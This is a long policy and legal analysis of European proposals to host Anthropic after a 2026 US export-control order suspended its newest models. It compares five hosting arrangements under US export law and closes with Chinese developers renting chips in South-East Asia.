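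Amodei came to Britain for one or two days in May. He had planned to travel on to another part of Europe, but cut the trip short. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's Latest AIs Are Making Customers Uneasy*, reported that he was due to meet 50 heads of large European companies at an event Anthropic organised in an Oxfordshire mansion. The former prime minister Rishi Sunak, now an adviser to the company, was among the guests. There is no public account of whether officials made their pitch.

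The dual listing, in London as well as New York, does not appear to have happened. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq, the New York exchange, in November 2026 under the ticker ANT, and that the company set aside up to 20% of the offering for retail investors. Anthropic could still add a London listing later, but it has much less reason to now that it has raised a record sum without one.

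Germany's dealings with Anthropic were older and more routine. By the end of 2025, before either dispute, the Bavarian government had welcomed a new Anthropic office in Munich as a milestone towards making the city Europe's tech capital, listing it after similar arrivals by Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Regional governments welcome most large employers in similar terms. The French politicians who reacted to the June order talked about dependence and supporting Mistral rather than inviting Anthropic.

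### Alexander Pröll's letter

Alexander Pröll, of the conservative People's Party, is a state secretary in the Austrian chancellor's office responsible for digitalisation. He was worried about foreign control of software before the June order. On 3 June, Pröll (2026) asked the upper house of the Austrian parliament to imagine that someone far from Vienna decided one morning to disable the software Austria uses to calculate taxes, pay pensions or manage patient records. He asked who would then protect the citizens.

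Nine days later he had a real example, although a milder one. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when Anthropic switched it off, so few public services can have depended on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic in the EU?*, wrote that the order cut off European businesses and public bodies that had built workflows around Anthropic's systems. They had built workflows around Claude in general, but can hardly have done so around the two models that the order named. They mainly lost the newest capability, and confidence that the other models would stay available.

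Pröll's letter to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen became public on 28 June. Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* reports that the Austrian government released the letter, but the government does not appear to have posted it on a website of its own, so it is known mainly through press quotations. Its central request was to explore together "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". Pröll said Europe could offer the company legal certainty, market access, capital and a set of values that suited it.

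Pröll did not say how any of this could happen. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) listed what he might have meant: a European subsidiary, an arrangement to keep customers' data in Europe, an equity stake or something looser. These options would have very different effects. Keeping data in Europe, for instance, would not have helped an Austrian user in June, because the problem was access to the model, not where the user's files were stored. "Participation" often means a shareholding in continental business usage, which would fit the mention of capital, but Pröll named no buyer or sum.

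The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* interpreted the proposal as moving the company's headquarters. None of the passages quoted in the press mentions a headquarters, and "establishment" could equally mean a branch. Pröll expected people to doubt that the idea was possible. He wrote that "the real question is not whether it is easy" but whether Europeans wanted to shape their technological future or administer others' decisions.

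The four inducements differ in value. Legal certainty was a sensible offer to a company that had just received an order with 90 minutes' notice. But the EU had recently amended its AI Act, and its AI Office was due to start enforcing the rules for the most capable models on 2 August, so Anthropic could not yet know how those rules would work in practice.

Market access is a weaker incentive, because Anthropic already sells to the EU's 450 million people from San Francisco. It would become a reason to move only if the EU gave companies based in the EU some advantage, such as preference in public contracts, or threatened to exclude others. There is no sign that Pröll proposed either. According to The Decoder, Europe has a little leverage as a customer, because American labs count on European revenue to help pay for training and data centres.

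Pröll argued most passionately from values. He praised Anthropic for putting safety before speed and wrote that "This company would not be constrained in Europe; it would be set free." The Decoder replied that he had misjudged the company, which it considers deeply patriotic. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic objected to mass surveillance of Americans, and surveillance of foreigners was not an issue. The National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, reportedly uses Anthropic's models. The objection is fair, because a lab can share European views on AI safety and still see itself as an American company that works for American security.

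Judging by the passages the press has quoted, Pröll also seems to have left out computing power and electricity, which a frontier lab needs more than a welcoming government, and what Anthropic would owe Europe in return. The Next Web saw the implied bargain as a jurisdiction for the company in exchange for secure access for the continent, and noted that this fits poorly with the EU's usual preference for home-grown companies such as Mistral. Someone who cares most about ownership would fund Mistral even if its models were weaker. Pröll's approach makes sense only if access to the best model matters more than who owns it, and if hosting the company would secure that access.

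### The replies

Virkkunen's office had not responded publicly by 29 June, and no later reply appears to be on record. Pröll's complaint was most justified when the letter came out, because Washington had just restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of American organisations but no European ones. Two days later the Commerce Department withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 became available again before the Commission could reasonably have studied the proposal.

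The Commission also took a different approach. Two weeks earlier, Virkkunen had called on Washington to cooperate and assured it that Europe was and would remain a reliable partner, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026). The Commission had held talks with the US government about restoring access, and publicly inviting one of America's most valuable companies to leave would have made it awkward to continue them. According to Euronews (2026), the Commission also argued that Europe's existing laws on cybersecurity and AI could help it manage the new risks on its own terms, an argument that does not depend on where a lab is based.

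That summer the Commission produced an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the EU's AI Office, told members of the European Parliament on 14 July that it included a blueprint for organising access to the models and for dealing with their providers over which users to trust. The plan would make the EU a better-organised customer but would not change where the models are hosted.

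Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the Austrian proposal, and it does not seem to have said publicly whether it would consider relocating. Its best opportunity to do so was the same hearing on 14 July, before the Parliament's internal market committee. The committee had asked for Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy, but Anthropic sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff.

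Greenberg acknowledged that the technology was bringing "additional geopolitical complexity". He said that Anthropic would keep working with the US government to find a sustainable framework that gave customers and governments predictability, and that it welcomed its conversations with the Commission, the AI Office and ENISA. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that the Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak told Politico the hearing had made it clear that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe".

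Van Sparrentak's conclusion probably goes too far, since Anthropic was negotiating with ENISA at the time. But Greenberg's answer shows that the company expected a solution to come from an agreement with Washington that would make foreign access predictable, rather than from moving beyond US control.

### Whether public invitations help

Nearly four months before Pröll's letter, the policy writer Anton Leicht had advised against such letters in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* He wrote it in March 2026, about a week after the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Some Europeans were already suggesting that the company might leave. Leicht favours drawing American labs closer to allied countries, but he thought that publicly inviting one to relocate would set back that effort.

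Leicht argues that Anthropic cannot leave because it depends on American computing power and American investors. The administration knows this, so an offer from abroad gives the company no bargaining power. It does help the company's opponents, who can present a firm courted by foreign governments as disloyal. If the invitation becomes a big story, Anthropic has to turn it down "visibly and credibly" to avoid further retaliation, and so publicly rejects Europe before anyone has had time to discuss a smaller, more realistic step. Leicht asked people who liked the idea to avoid open letters and big public statements.

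He also reported the reasons others gave for making an offer anyway. It might strengthen Anthropic's bargaining position against the Pentagon, and it might force democratic governments to coordinate. The second reason seems better. Pröll wrote to the Commission, not the company, and The Next Web points out that such a move raises legal, competition and security questions that no single member state can settle. Someone has to put the idea to the other governments, and it is hard to do that among 27 countries without the press finding out. Gustavo Carriconde, a professor at Universidade Paulista in Brazil, told McCann that the letter did not mean Anthropic was moving, but that Europe was now openly debating whether hosting major AI capabilities should be a strategic priority.

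Leicht's point about leverage is also less convincing when the offer is smaller. Nobody in Washington would believe a threat to move the whole company, but Anthropic could credibly threaten to hire its next thousand researchers in London instead of San Francisco, because that would not require giving up its American data centres or its listing.

The response to the Austrian letter does not settle the argument. Anthropic said nothing rather than visibly rejecting the proposal, and the government lifted the controls two days later, so there is no sign that the letter hurt the company. But Leicht's warning was about an invitation that became a major story. This one came from a junior minister, had no detail and lost its urgency within days, so Anthropic could easily ignore it. A formal offer from the Commission, with money attached, would be much harder to ignore and so a better test of his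 prediction.

### Leicht's alternative

Leicht would rather see American labs stay American but place a sizeable minority of their computing power, business and government work in allied democracies. He would be as happy with OpenAI or Google DeepMind as with Anthropic, and would take Meta "in a pinch".

He expects the hosts to gain in three ways. If a lab broke a contract to supply its latest model, a country hosting its data centres could retaliate by shutting them down. Countries that together hosted, say, a tenth of the world's inference capacity could cause a price shock by switching it off, much as oil exporters with modest market shares have done. They could also tax some of the profits if AI systems replace workers and income-tax revenue falls.

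To achieve this, he suggests that a group of governments first ask the labs what would persuade them to expand, and he lists some likely answers. His list is far more specific than anything reported from London or Vienna.

| Inducement | What Leicht proposes | Nearest British or Austrian equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Government contracts | Long-term use of the lab's models in public administration and national security | None reported; Pröll mentioned only "market access" |
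| Industrial bottlenecks | Preferential access to chip-making equipment for custom chips, and to advanced manufacturing | None reported |
| Capital | Large established firms, sovereign wealth funds and pension funds as investors | Pröll's "capital", with no sum; a London listing |
| Copyright and data protection | Exemptions that let labs train at least as freely as in America | None reported |
| Energy and permits | Fast approval of data centres, with their own gas turbines or small nuclear reactors | None reported |
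| Corporate tax | Rates that compete with American ones | None reported, though Britain's existing rate is an attraction |
| Shared costs | A coalition that divides the investment, the risks and the tax revenue | Pröll's request that EU countries explore the idea together |
| Reassurance | Close contact with Washington, which could set limits on technology transfer | None reported |

Some of these are within a government's immediate control. A ministry can sign a contract for Claude without new legislation, and Leicht thinks the Pentagon dispute made this a good moment to do so. He wants governments to make data centres easy to build and let the companies pay for them, rather than build them themselves in the hope that a lab will come.

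Some evidence supports the items on copyright and energy. In April, days before announcing its larger London workforce, OpenAI withdrew from a big data-centre project in north-east England. Shehadi attributes the decision to high energy costs and concern about Britain's future copyright law. Britain therefore attracted hundreds of AI jobs that month but lost a data centre, which matters much more to Leicht's scheme. Offices bring in tax revenue and expertise, but they don't provide the computing capacity a government needs to run a model.

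The list would also be politically difficult for ministers to accept. Domestic AI companies would object to subsidies for American rivals, and Leicht expects others to call the plan a gamble on American promises or an admission of defeat. The costs would be hard to share, because every country in the coalition would have to contribute but only some would get the data centres. He thinks the EU could not manage the plan alone and suggests starting with Canada and Europe more broadly, with Britain in a leading role.

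Later events have undermined the condition about reassuring Washington more than the others. Leicht thought the administration could accept the plan if its allies presented it as buying American, because the administration was generally relaxed about AI capabilities leaving the country. Three months later, the administration issued the June order. It later lifted the controls, which makes Leicht's assumption look less wrong than it did in June, but a host government could no longer rely on it.

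If Washington can limit what technology a lab moves abroad, it can approve the European data centre and still keep the newest weights in the United States, a further difficulty that Leicht only partly addresses. The host would then have buildings, jobs and some bargaining power over the company, but would need American permission for the model it most wanted.

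## Five ways to host a lab abroad, and how far US law follows each

"Hosting" Anthropic could mean running its models on servers in Frankfurt or moving the company's legal seat to Vienna. US export law can apply to a technology, to the people who work on it, or to the company that controls it. The five arrangements differ mainly in which of these leaves American control.

| Arrangement | What moves to Europe | Who can switch the service off | Main US powers that still apply |
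|---|---|---|---|
| Lab-run servers | A copy of the weights, and the inference | The lab and its cloud provider, both American | Orders to either company; licences for new weights; reexport rules |
| European operator | A copy of the weights, under a contract | The operator, and the lab if the contract allows it | Licences for weights and updates; reexport rules; control of US chips |
| European training | The training of some models | The lab | Orders to the lab; US-person rules; a new foreign-product rule; control of US chips |
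| European subsidiary | Staff, servers, weights and daily decisions | The subsidiary's managers, and the parent as owner | Orders to the parent; licences for weights; US-person rules for American staff |
| Relocated parent | The company's legal home and headquarters | The European parent, for whatever runs outside the United States | Licences for technology made in the United States; control of US data centres and chips; tax law |

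### The rules that apply outside the United States

An item of US origin stays subject to the Export Administration Regulations wherever it goes. A German company that received model weights from Anthropic would therefore need any licence the regulations require before sending them to Vienna or giving them to another German company. According to Mayer Brown, the June order covered such reexports and in-country transfers as well as exports. These rules clearly apply to goods, software and technical information, but it is unsettled whether they apply to a model's answers. Most American products, though subject to the regulations, can go to Germany or Austria without a licence.

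The regulations also generally cover a foreign-made item if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% for a few embargoed destinations. Foreign-direct-product rules cover certain items made abroad using specified American technology, or in a plant that depends on it, even if the items contain no American parts. In 2020 the United States used such a rule to cut Huawei off from chips made in Taiwan.

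The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration never enforced, included a foreign-product rule for model weights. According to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the controls applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations and extended to certain weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with US technology or equipment. Nearly every chip a frontier lab could buy fits that description, so training in Europe would not have avoided the rule. BIS deleted the entry for weights in November 2026, and the remaining foreign-product rules mainly cover chips, supercomputers, military goods and particular countries or blacklisted companies.

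Section 744.6 of the regulations separately restricts how "US persons" may support certain foreign activities, even when no American item is involved. US persons include citizens and green-card holders anywhere in the world, companies incorporated in the United States and anyone physically in the country. A company incorporated in Austria is not a US person, even if an American company owns it.

Congress tied this power to particular dangers, mainly weapons of mass destruction and foreign military, security and intelligence services, so it is not a general power to stop Americans from working for a European lab. But BIS has interpreted it broadly before. In October 2022 it required licences for Americans who supported advanced chip factories in China, and many American engineers there stopped work within days. Nobody seems to have tested whether the power could cover an American researcher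 who updates a model in Vienna. Commerce would probably have to argue, as it did in June, that the model might reach Chinese or Russian military intelligence.

### European servers run by the lab

This arrangement existed before the June order. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, launched Fable 5 on 9 June in two regions (groups of data centres), one in Northern Virginia and one in Stockholm. AWS sells access to the model through a service called Bedrock.

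AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5* lists three ways Bedrock can handle a request: process it in the region where it arrives, send it to another region in the same part of the world, or send it anywhere. In June, Stockholm offered all three, which means that a working copy of the weights was in Sweden. Customers who connected through Frankfurt, Paris, Milan or several other European regions could choose routing that stayed within Europe, so an Austrian company could have had its questions answered entirely on European machines.

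That made no difference on 12 June, when AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". The notice is preserved in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), a page on a site that collects status reports. The site lists the incident under Northern Virginia, but the wording makes no exception for Stockholm. Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* carried the same announcement.

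Evidence from the other providers is consistent but less informative about Europe. GitHub (2026), which offers Claude inside its Copilot programming assistant, suspended Fable 5 across every version of Copilot the same day. The release notes in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) record the launch on 9 June but no suspension. However, a later post on the Google Cloud community forum said that Fable 5 would be "returning soon", so it must have been suspended there too. On 30 June Anthropic promised to restore the model on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, which confirms that it had been unavailable on all three.

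So a server's location gave no protection by itself. Customers in Stockholm lost the model that evening, regardless of what a court might have decided later. This does not prove that Commerce had the power to stop a Swedish server from answering Swedish customers, because the shutdown was worldwide and no court examined the Swedish case separately.

The AWS notice also shows that a second company was already operating the model. Bedrock runs Claude within Amazon's own security boundary, and Anthropic had to ask Amazon to turn the model off, which it did at once. Amazon had little reason to refuse, because it is an American company and one of Anthropic's largest investors, and its own researchers had found the jailbreak behind the order. An independent operator helps only if it is willing and legally able to refuse such a request.

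Fable 5 became harder to use on purely European servers after it came back. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Anthropic's models, found on 1 July that the model was listed in Ireland but no longer in Stockholm. A later version of AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists the model in every European region, including Stockholm and Ireland, as available only through worldwide routing. AWS gives no reason for the change, which a shortage of capacity could explain at least as well as the order.

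Microsoft's customers had even less assurance about location. Its Swedish endpoint for Claude could pass requests to machines anywhere in the world, according to InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Anthropic runs the inference for Claude on Foundry, whereas Microsoft runs OpenAI's models and offers to keep their processing within the EU. InfoQ quotes a consultant whose client, a big Dutch bank, does not allow Claude through Foundry for this reason. Processing within the EU would settle the bank's concern about where its data goes, but it would not keep the model running if Microsoft or Anthropic had to turn it off.

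### A European operator that holds the weights

In this arrangement, Anthropic would license a copy of its weights to a European operator, which would run the model on its own machines and sell access. The operator could be a telecoms company, a cloud provider or a public body. The contract would presumably set limits on use, require strong security and give Anthropic a share of the revenue.

Suppose a lawyer in Vienna asks Fable 5 to check a contract, and the model runs in Frankfurt on a server owned by an American cloud company. Then suppose that a German operator holds the weights instead. (In June the inference would probably have taken place in Stockholm, but the analysis is the same with Sweden in place of Germany.)

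| Transfer | American-owned server in Frankfurt | German operator in Frankfurt |
|---|---|---|
| Weights go from California to Frankfurt | An export, for which Commerce can require a licence. Settled | The same, and the licence can set conditions on the operator. Settled |
| The question goes from Vienna to Frankfurt | No American item moves | No American item moves |
| The answer goes from Frankfurt to Vienna | A reexport only if access to a model counts as one. Untested | The same, but Commerce would have to enforce it against a German company. Untested |
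| A copy of both goes to the lab for safety review | Not an export, though it exposes the data to US legal demands | Happens only if the contract requires it |
| Engineers in California send repairs and software | An export of software or technology. Settled | The same, though the operator could manage for a time without them |
| Improved weights or safeguards arrive | A new export. Settled | A new export. Settled |
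| A backup of the weights goes to Vienna | A reexport. Settled | A reexport. Settled |
| An Austrian engineer in Frankfurt gets access to the weights | Probably a deemed reexport to Austria, with exceptions for some regular employees | The same |

If the server were American-owned, these legal distinctions would hardly matter when an order arrived. Anthropic and the cloud company have their headquarters, most of their staff and most of their assets in the United States. They would probably obey a legally doubtful order before arguing about it, as Anthropic did.

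An "is informed" letter binds the company that receives it, and the June letter went to Anthropic, not to the German operator. A licence requirement applies to movements, so a copy of the weights that stays on a machine in Frankfurt does not break the rules by being there. To stop the service, Commerce would have to write to the operator as well and claim that each answer sent to Vienna was a reexport. The operator could keep serving customers while it challenged that claim, a risk Anthropic could not take.

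It would still be risky. The Commerce Department can put a foreign company on its Entity List, and American suppliers then need a licence to sell it controlled items or, in many cases, anything covered by the regulations. An operator that depends on Nvidia chips and American software would have to decide whether hosting one model was worth the risk of losing them. A small company with no American business and enough spare parts might take that risk, but a big telecoms group probably would not.

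The operator would be safer if it used the model only for itself. An Austrian ministry that kept the weights in its own building and let only its own Austrian staff use them would not be passing anything to anyone. Even if access to a model counts as an export, it is hard to find a reexport or an in-country transfer in that arrangement. Conditions in the original licence could still apply, but the ministry would not depend on how the dispute about answers is resolved. But the arrangement would not protect any of the country's businesses.

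The contract may be a bigger weakness than export law. Anthropic would almost certainly ask for the right to suspend the service after a security failure or a change in US law. If it had had that right in June, it would have used it, just as it asked Amazon to cut access in every region. A European government that wants continuity therefore has to get the suspension clause removed or limited, and Anthropic has good reasons to refuse, since the operator would hold the company's most valuable asset.

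Safety review creates a similar difficulty. AWS told customers at launch that, for models at the level of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic required the right to keep all inputs and outputs for 30 days, and that the data would leave Amazon's security boundary. Anthropic uses the records to find patterns of misuse that no single conversation reveals. A European operator could send its records to San Francisco, which would make the arrangement more dependent on the lab. It could instead employ its own reviewers, but Anthropic would then need to trust them with a job it has so far kept for itself.

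### Training some models in Europe

Training in Europe changes where the weights originate. If Anthropic trained a model in a Swedish data centre and kept the weights there, nobody would have exported them from the United States. This matters more than it did a year ago because, since the weights entry was deleted in November, no published rule explicitly covers weights made abroad on American-designed chips.

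The remaining test is the 25% threshold for American content. Anthropic would use training code, research results and probably data from California, and it would have to work out whether any of this was "controlled" content and how much of the finished model's value it represented. There is no accepted method for doing this, because the American contribution to a set of weights can't be separated out like an American engine in an aircraft. A company and the Commerce Department could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the company's model was European.

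The answer matters because section 744.22, which Lutnick used in June, lets BIS require licences only for items subject to the regulations. If the weights are not subject to them, BIS cannot make them so by sending a letter. The company would still have to control where copies went, because everything located in the United States is subject to the regulations. A copy sent to San Francisco for research would need any applicable licence to leave again. A lab whose researchers compare and reuse models every day would find it burdensome to keep copies out of the United States.

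Washington could also close the gap quickly. BIS has written a foreign-product rule for weights before and could issue another with immediate effect, as it did with its November rule on chips. European officials should therefore treat the gap as temporary.

Even a perfect legal argument about the weights would not have changed who controlled them. Anthropic would still have owned the model, and the government could still have threatened its managers in San Francisco, who are US persons, with prosecution. They had 90 minutes to comply in June, and it is hard to imagine them refusing on the grounds that the weights were made in Sweden.

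### A European subsidiary with its own staff and control

Anthropic already has employees in London and Munich, but an office run from San Francisco adds little protection. The option worth considering is a European company that has its own servers, model weights and engineers, and whose managers the parent cannot simply overrule.

American law treats such a subsidiary as foreign. It is not a US person under section 744.6, although its American employees are. Any licence requirement would still apply when the parent sends it weights and when the subsidiary sends them on. Formally, its position is close to that of an independent operator.

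The difference is that an American parent owns the subsidiary. The US government can threaten the parent with penalties, and the parent can usually replace the subsidiary's directors, cut its budget or end its licence. To prevent this, the founders would have to give up some control in advance, for example by giving European trustees the decisive votes or the host government a veto over a shutdown. Investors would probably want compensation, because they would be paying for a business their company could not fully control.

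The 1982 dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe is a useful precedent from outside AI. In June of that year, President Reagan barred foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors anyway, and the subsidiary complied. The Commerce Department then cut it off from American goods and technology. Reagan dropped the sanctions in November, after months of protest from European governments.

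The case suggests that a host state can make a local subsidiary keep working if the machines and workers are on its territory. But losing access to the parent's technology would hurt an AI subsidiary sooner than a compressor maker, because a frontier lab's customers expect a better model every few months, while a compressor keeps pumping gas once delivered. The allies were also united in 1982 and had large contracts at stake. They might not be as united in a dispute over a model that the US government considered a cyberweapon.

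Amazon has tried a version of this structure for ordinary cloud services. Its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany has a separate local company and staff who live in the EU. AWS does not list that region in its general availability table for Fable 5. The sovereign cloud could be a model for organising local control, but it has not shown what happens when the US government gives the American owner an order that the European staff do not want to carry out.

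### Moving the parent company

Moving the parent company is the most dramatic option, and some Europeans wanted to try it well before June. Oisín Cahalane, in *Europe’s AI Problem Is Familiar, Here’s What They Should Do About It*, argued that Europe should have invited Amodei to base Anthropic there after the Pentagon blacklisted the company. Cahalane also recognised the main obstacle, that the United States could cut a "Europeanised" Anthropic off from Nvidia's chips and the cloud services it needs.

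The corporate step is possible but expensive. An American company usually moves by creating a new foreign parent and exchanging its old shares for shares in the new one. Since 2004, federal tax law has treated that foreign parent as an American company if the old shareholders own at least 80% of it afterwards. This is settled law, and Congress wrote it to discourage such moves. Groups are exempt if they already do substantial business in the new country, which roughly means having a quarter of their staff, assets and income there. Anthropic falls far short of that in every European state. It could therefore move and still pay American tax as before, while some of its shareholders could owe tax on their gains from the exchange.

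Leicht raised a further financial objection in March, when Anthropic was still preparing to go public. A move would have meant restarting the preparations, reassuring the banks and letting OpenAI go public first. Anthropic has since listed in New York, so that objection no longer applies. But its directors would now have to explain to public shareholders why a costly move served their interests.

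Moving a lab's headquarters would not change the origin of its existing technology, so weights, code and research created in California would still need any applicable licence to leave the United States. The same would apply to new models if the company kept training on machines in the United States. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* advised American cloud providers to ask whether a customer meant to export the model it was training and, if so, to apply for any necessary licence or warn the customer to do so. That rule is no longer in force, but sending weights from a data centre in Virginia to Vienna is still an export.

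Leicht expects that the Trump administration would go further and restrict a departing Anthropic's use of American data centres, even if it rented them through a US subsidiary. He thinks the government could do this "quite easily" by controlling both remote access and the chips themselves. That seems right for chips the company wants to install in Europe. It is less certain for chips already in America, because Commerce has long advised that renting out computing power is not an export, and Congress has not yet passed the bill that would change this. Sanctions law might work instead, or an informal warning to Amazon and Google might be enough.

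A foreign headquarters could also make the company easier to punish. The Entity List is for foreign parties, so Commerce could list a European Anthropic but not an American one. The new chip rule also already favours American companies. As Morrison Foerster explains, it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. An Anthropic based in Vienna would lose that exemption for any data centre in those countries.

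*New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) presents the rule as a measure against China, but a lab considering a move to Europe would have to assume that the same headquarters test could one day apply to it.

### What would have kept running in June

The AWS notice shows that the servers run by the lab stopped. A model trained in Europe would almost certainly have stopped too, because the same managers in San Francisco controlled it. An ordinary subsidiary would have followed its parent's instructions. Only a European operator, a subsidiary that its parent could not overrule, or a relocated parent would have had a realistic chance of keeping Fable 5 available.

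Relocating the parent company would have protected only part of its service. Commerce could still have stopped the machines in the United States, where Anthropic has most of its computing power. Customers around the world would then have competed for whatever capacity the company had in Europe.

The European operator comes out best, but only if its contract did not let Anthropic suspend the model, it was willing to ignore or dispute an American letter, and it already had the weights. People who favour this arrangement may underestimate the last condition. Fable 5 was three days old when the order came. Amazon had the model in Stockholm on the first day, so fast delivery is technically possible, but Anthropic has worked closely with Amazon for years. A new European operator might well have still been waiting for a security check, and would then have held only older models, which the order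 did not cover.

If the operator did have the weights, it could have kept running the model throughout the interruption, which lasted almost three weeks. It would have needed electricity, working chips and engineers who understood the system. Because weights do not expire, its copy would have answered questions about as well on 30 June as on 12 June.

The European copy would also have kept the original safeguards. Anthropic spent those weeks training the classifier that blocks the Amazon jailbreak, and sending it to Frankfurt would have been another transfer that needed a Commerce license. The copy would therefore have remained vulnerable to the jailbreak that had alarmed Washington. The operator could have built its own filter or refused all cybersecurity questions, but American officials would have had a much stronger reason to act against it than they had against Anthropic.

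The copy would lose value over time. Fable 5's knowledge ends in January 2026. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 by September and was selling Fable 5.2 by December, so an operator using a copy frozen in June would already be well behind its American competitors. AWS's promise to keep Fable 5 available runs only to June 2027, which gives some idea of how long the industry expects a frontier model to stay useful. A frozen copy could serve a hospital or a ministry during a dispute lasting several months, but it would be a poor basis for competing with companies that had the current model.

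### Whether Washington would license it

The entry for weights is gone and no replacement has been published, so at present a lab probably doesn't need a licence to send an ordinary commercial model to Germany or Austria unless BIS sends a letter requiring one. Weights were evidently in Stockholm in June, and there is no public sign that Anthropic or Amazon had sought permission.

A deal that gave a European company its own copy would attract much more attention, and Anthropic now discusses its new models with US agencies before releasing them, so the company would almost certainly raise the plan with officials in advance. The government could then object privately or send a letter, and licensing would become the issue after all.

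The best guide to how BIS might decide is the Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published and its successor scrapped. Under the rule, BIS would generally have refused licences to export the most advanced closed weights, but with a presumption of approval for a group of close allies. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* lists Germany, France, Belgium and Denmark among them. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes these allies as lower-risk destinations eligible for much better treatment. Austria, whose minister proposed hosting Anthropic, was not on the list, so it would have faced a presumption of denial for the weights themselves, while Frankfurt could have expected approval.

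The Trump administration considered that rule too restrictive, so it might be more generous with an ordinary commercial model. Its behaviour in June suggests it would not be as generous with the most capable ones. Lutnick's first list of approved Mythos 5 users included no European organisation, although those users would never have held the weights. Since the administration hesitated even to let ENISA query the model, it is unlikely to let a European company keep a copy.

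An applicant would also have little idea what to promise. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* criticized Commerce in June for not explaining what steps would remove the threat or whether other models might face the same treatment.

Washington would probably approve the arrangement most readily if it kept some control. Licences routinely carry conditions, and BIS can revise, suspend or revoke them without notice. BIS could require American monitoring, forbid the operator to serve certain customers, or oblige it to stop the model on request. Revoking the licence would not bring back weights already sent abroad, but a shutdown condition would give the US government a direct legal claim on the operator, without having to argue that the model's answers are exports. A European government that accepted such a condition would have a local copy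 of the model but would still be about as exposed to an order like the one in June.

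## Chinese developers that moved work abroad after US chip restrictions

No American frontier lab has moved abroad to escape a US restriction, so the nearest evidence comes from China. Since October 2022, Nvidia and other suppliers have needed a US licence to sell their best AI chips there, and Chinese developers have responded by shifting some of their work to other countries. Most kept their companies at home and rented computing power abroad, which gave them several years of computing. Manus, a start-up whose software carries out tasks such as research and coding, moved its company to Singapore and then agreed to be bought by Meta. Meta had owned Manus for four months when Beijing ordered the parties to reverse the deal.

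### Renting chips in South-East Asia

Until November 2026 the American rules mostly controlled where a chip went and who received it, and BIS had long advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export. A Chinese developer could therefore use restricted chips without bringing them into China. For example, a data-centre company in Malaysia could buy servers with Nvidia chips and rent them to the developer, which would send over its training data. The developer's engineers could run the training remotely or fly in for a while. The developer could then copy the finished weights home or leave them on the rented servers to answer customers' questions.

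The Wall Street Journal described two cases in 2025. In one, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending that much data over the internet would have taken too long. They loaded the data onto about 300 rented servers and planned to take the finished model home. In the other, the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a data centre in Jakarta whose customer was the Shanghai firm INF Tech.

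Moving work abroad has become widespread. Companies with some Chinese ownership or Chinese customers built at least 29 of the 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a New York Times analysis summarised in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026). The customers include Alibaba and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Much of the money was American. By late September, Wall Street banks, hedge funds and public pension managers had put almost $7.5 billion into firms with Chinese ties that build, supply or run the region's data centres.

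The count is a rough guide at best. It can include a data centre because the builder has a Chinese customer, however little computing that customer uses, and ByteDance would need servers in the region for TikTok even if it trained no models there. The analysis still shows that renting abroad was an ordinary and fairly open business with ordinary investors.

Smuggling differs from moving work abroad because it brings the chips themselves into China, but officials in Washington can find it hard to tell the two apart. The best-known example is Megaspeed, a Singapore computing provider. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Alice Huang founded the company in 2023, that Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, and that it became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia. US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing Nvidia chips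 to China. Bloomberg also found that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang.

### How Washington responded

At the start of 2026, US policy was moving slightly in China's favour. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that from 15 January BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences to export certain chips to China, such as Nvidia's H200, and began judging applications case by case. Sellers had to certify that there was enough supply in the United States, submit the chips to independent testing there, and set up safeguards on remote use. For a few months, Washington relaxed its limits on direct sales while leaving most offshore rentals unrestricted.

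The November rule on remote access ended that tolerance. It requires a licence once a data centre anywhere in the world provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip has nearly 16,000 units, so about 760 of them reach the limit. The 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta would provide roughly seven times the limit.

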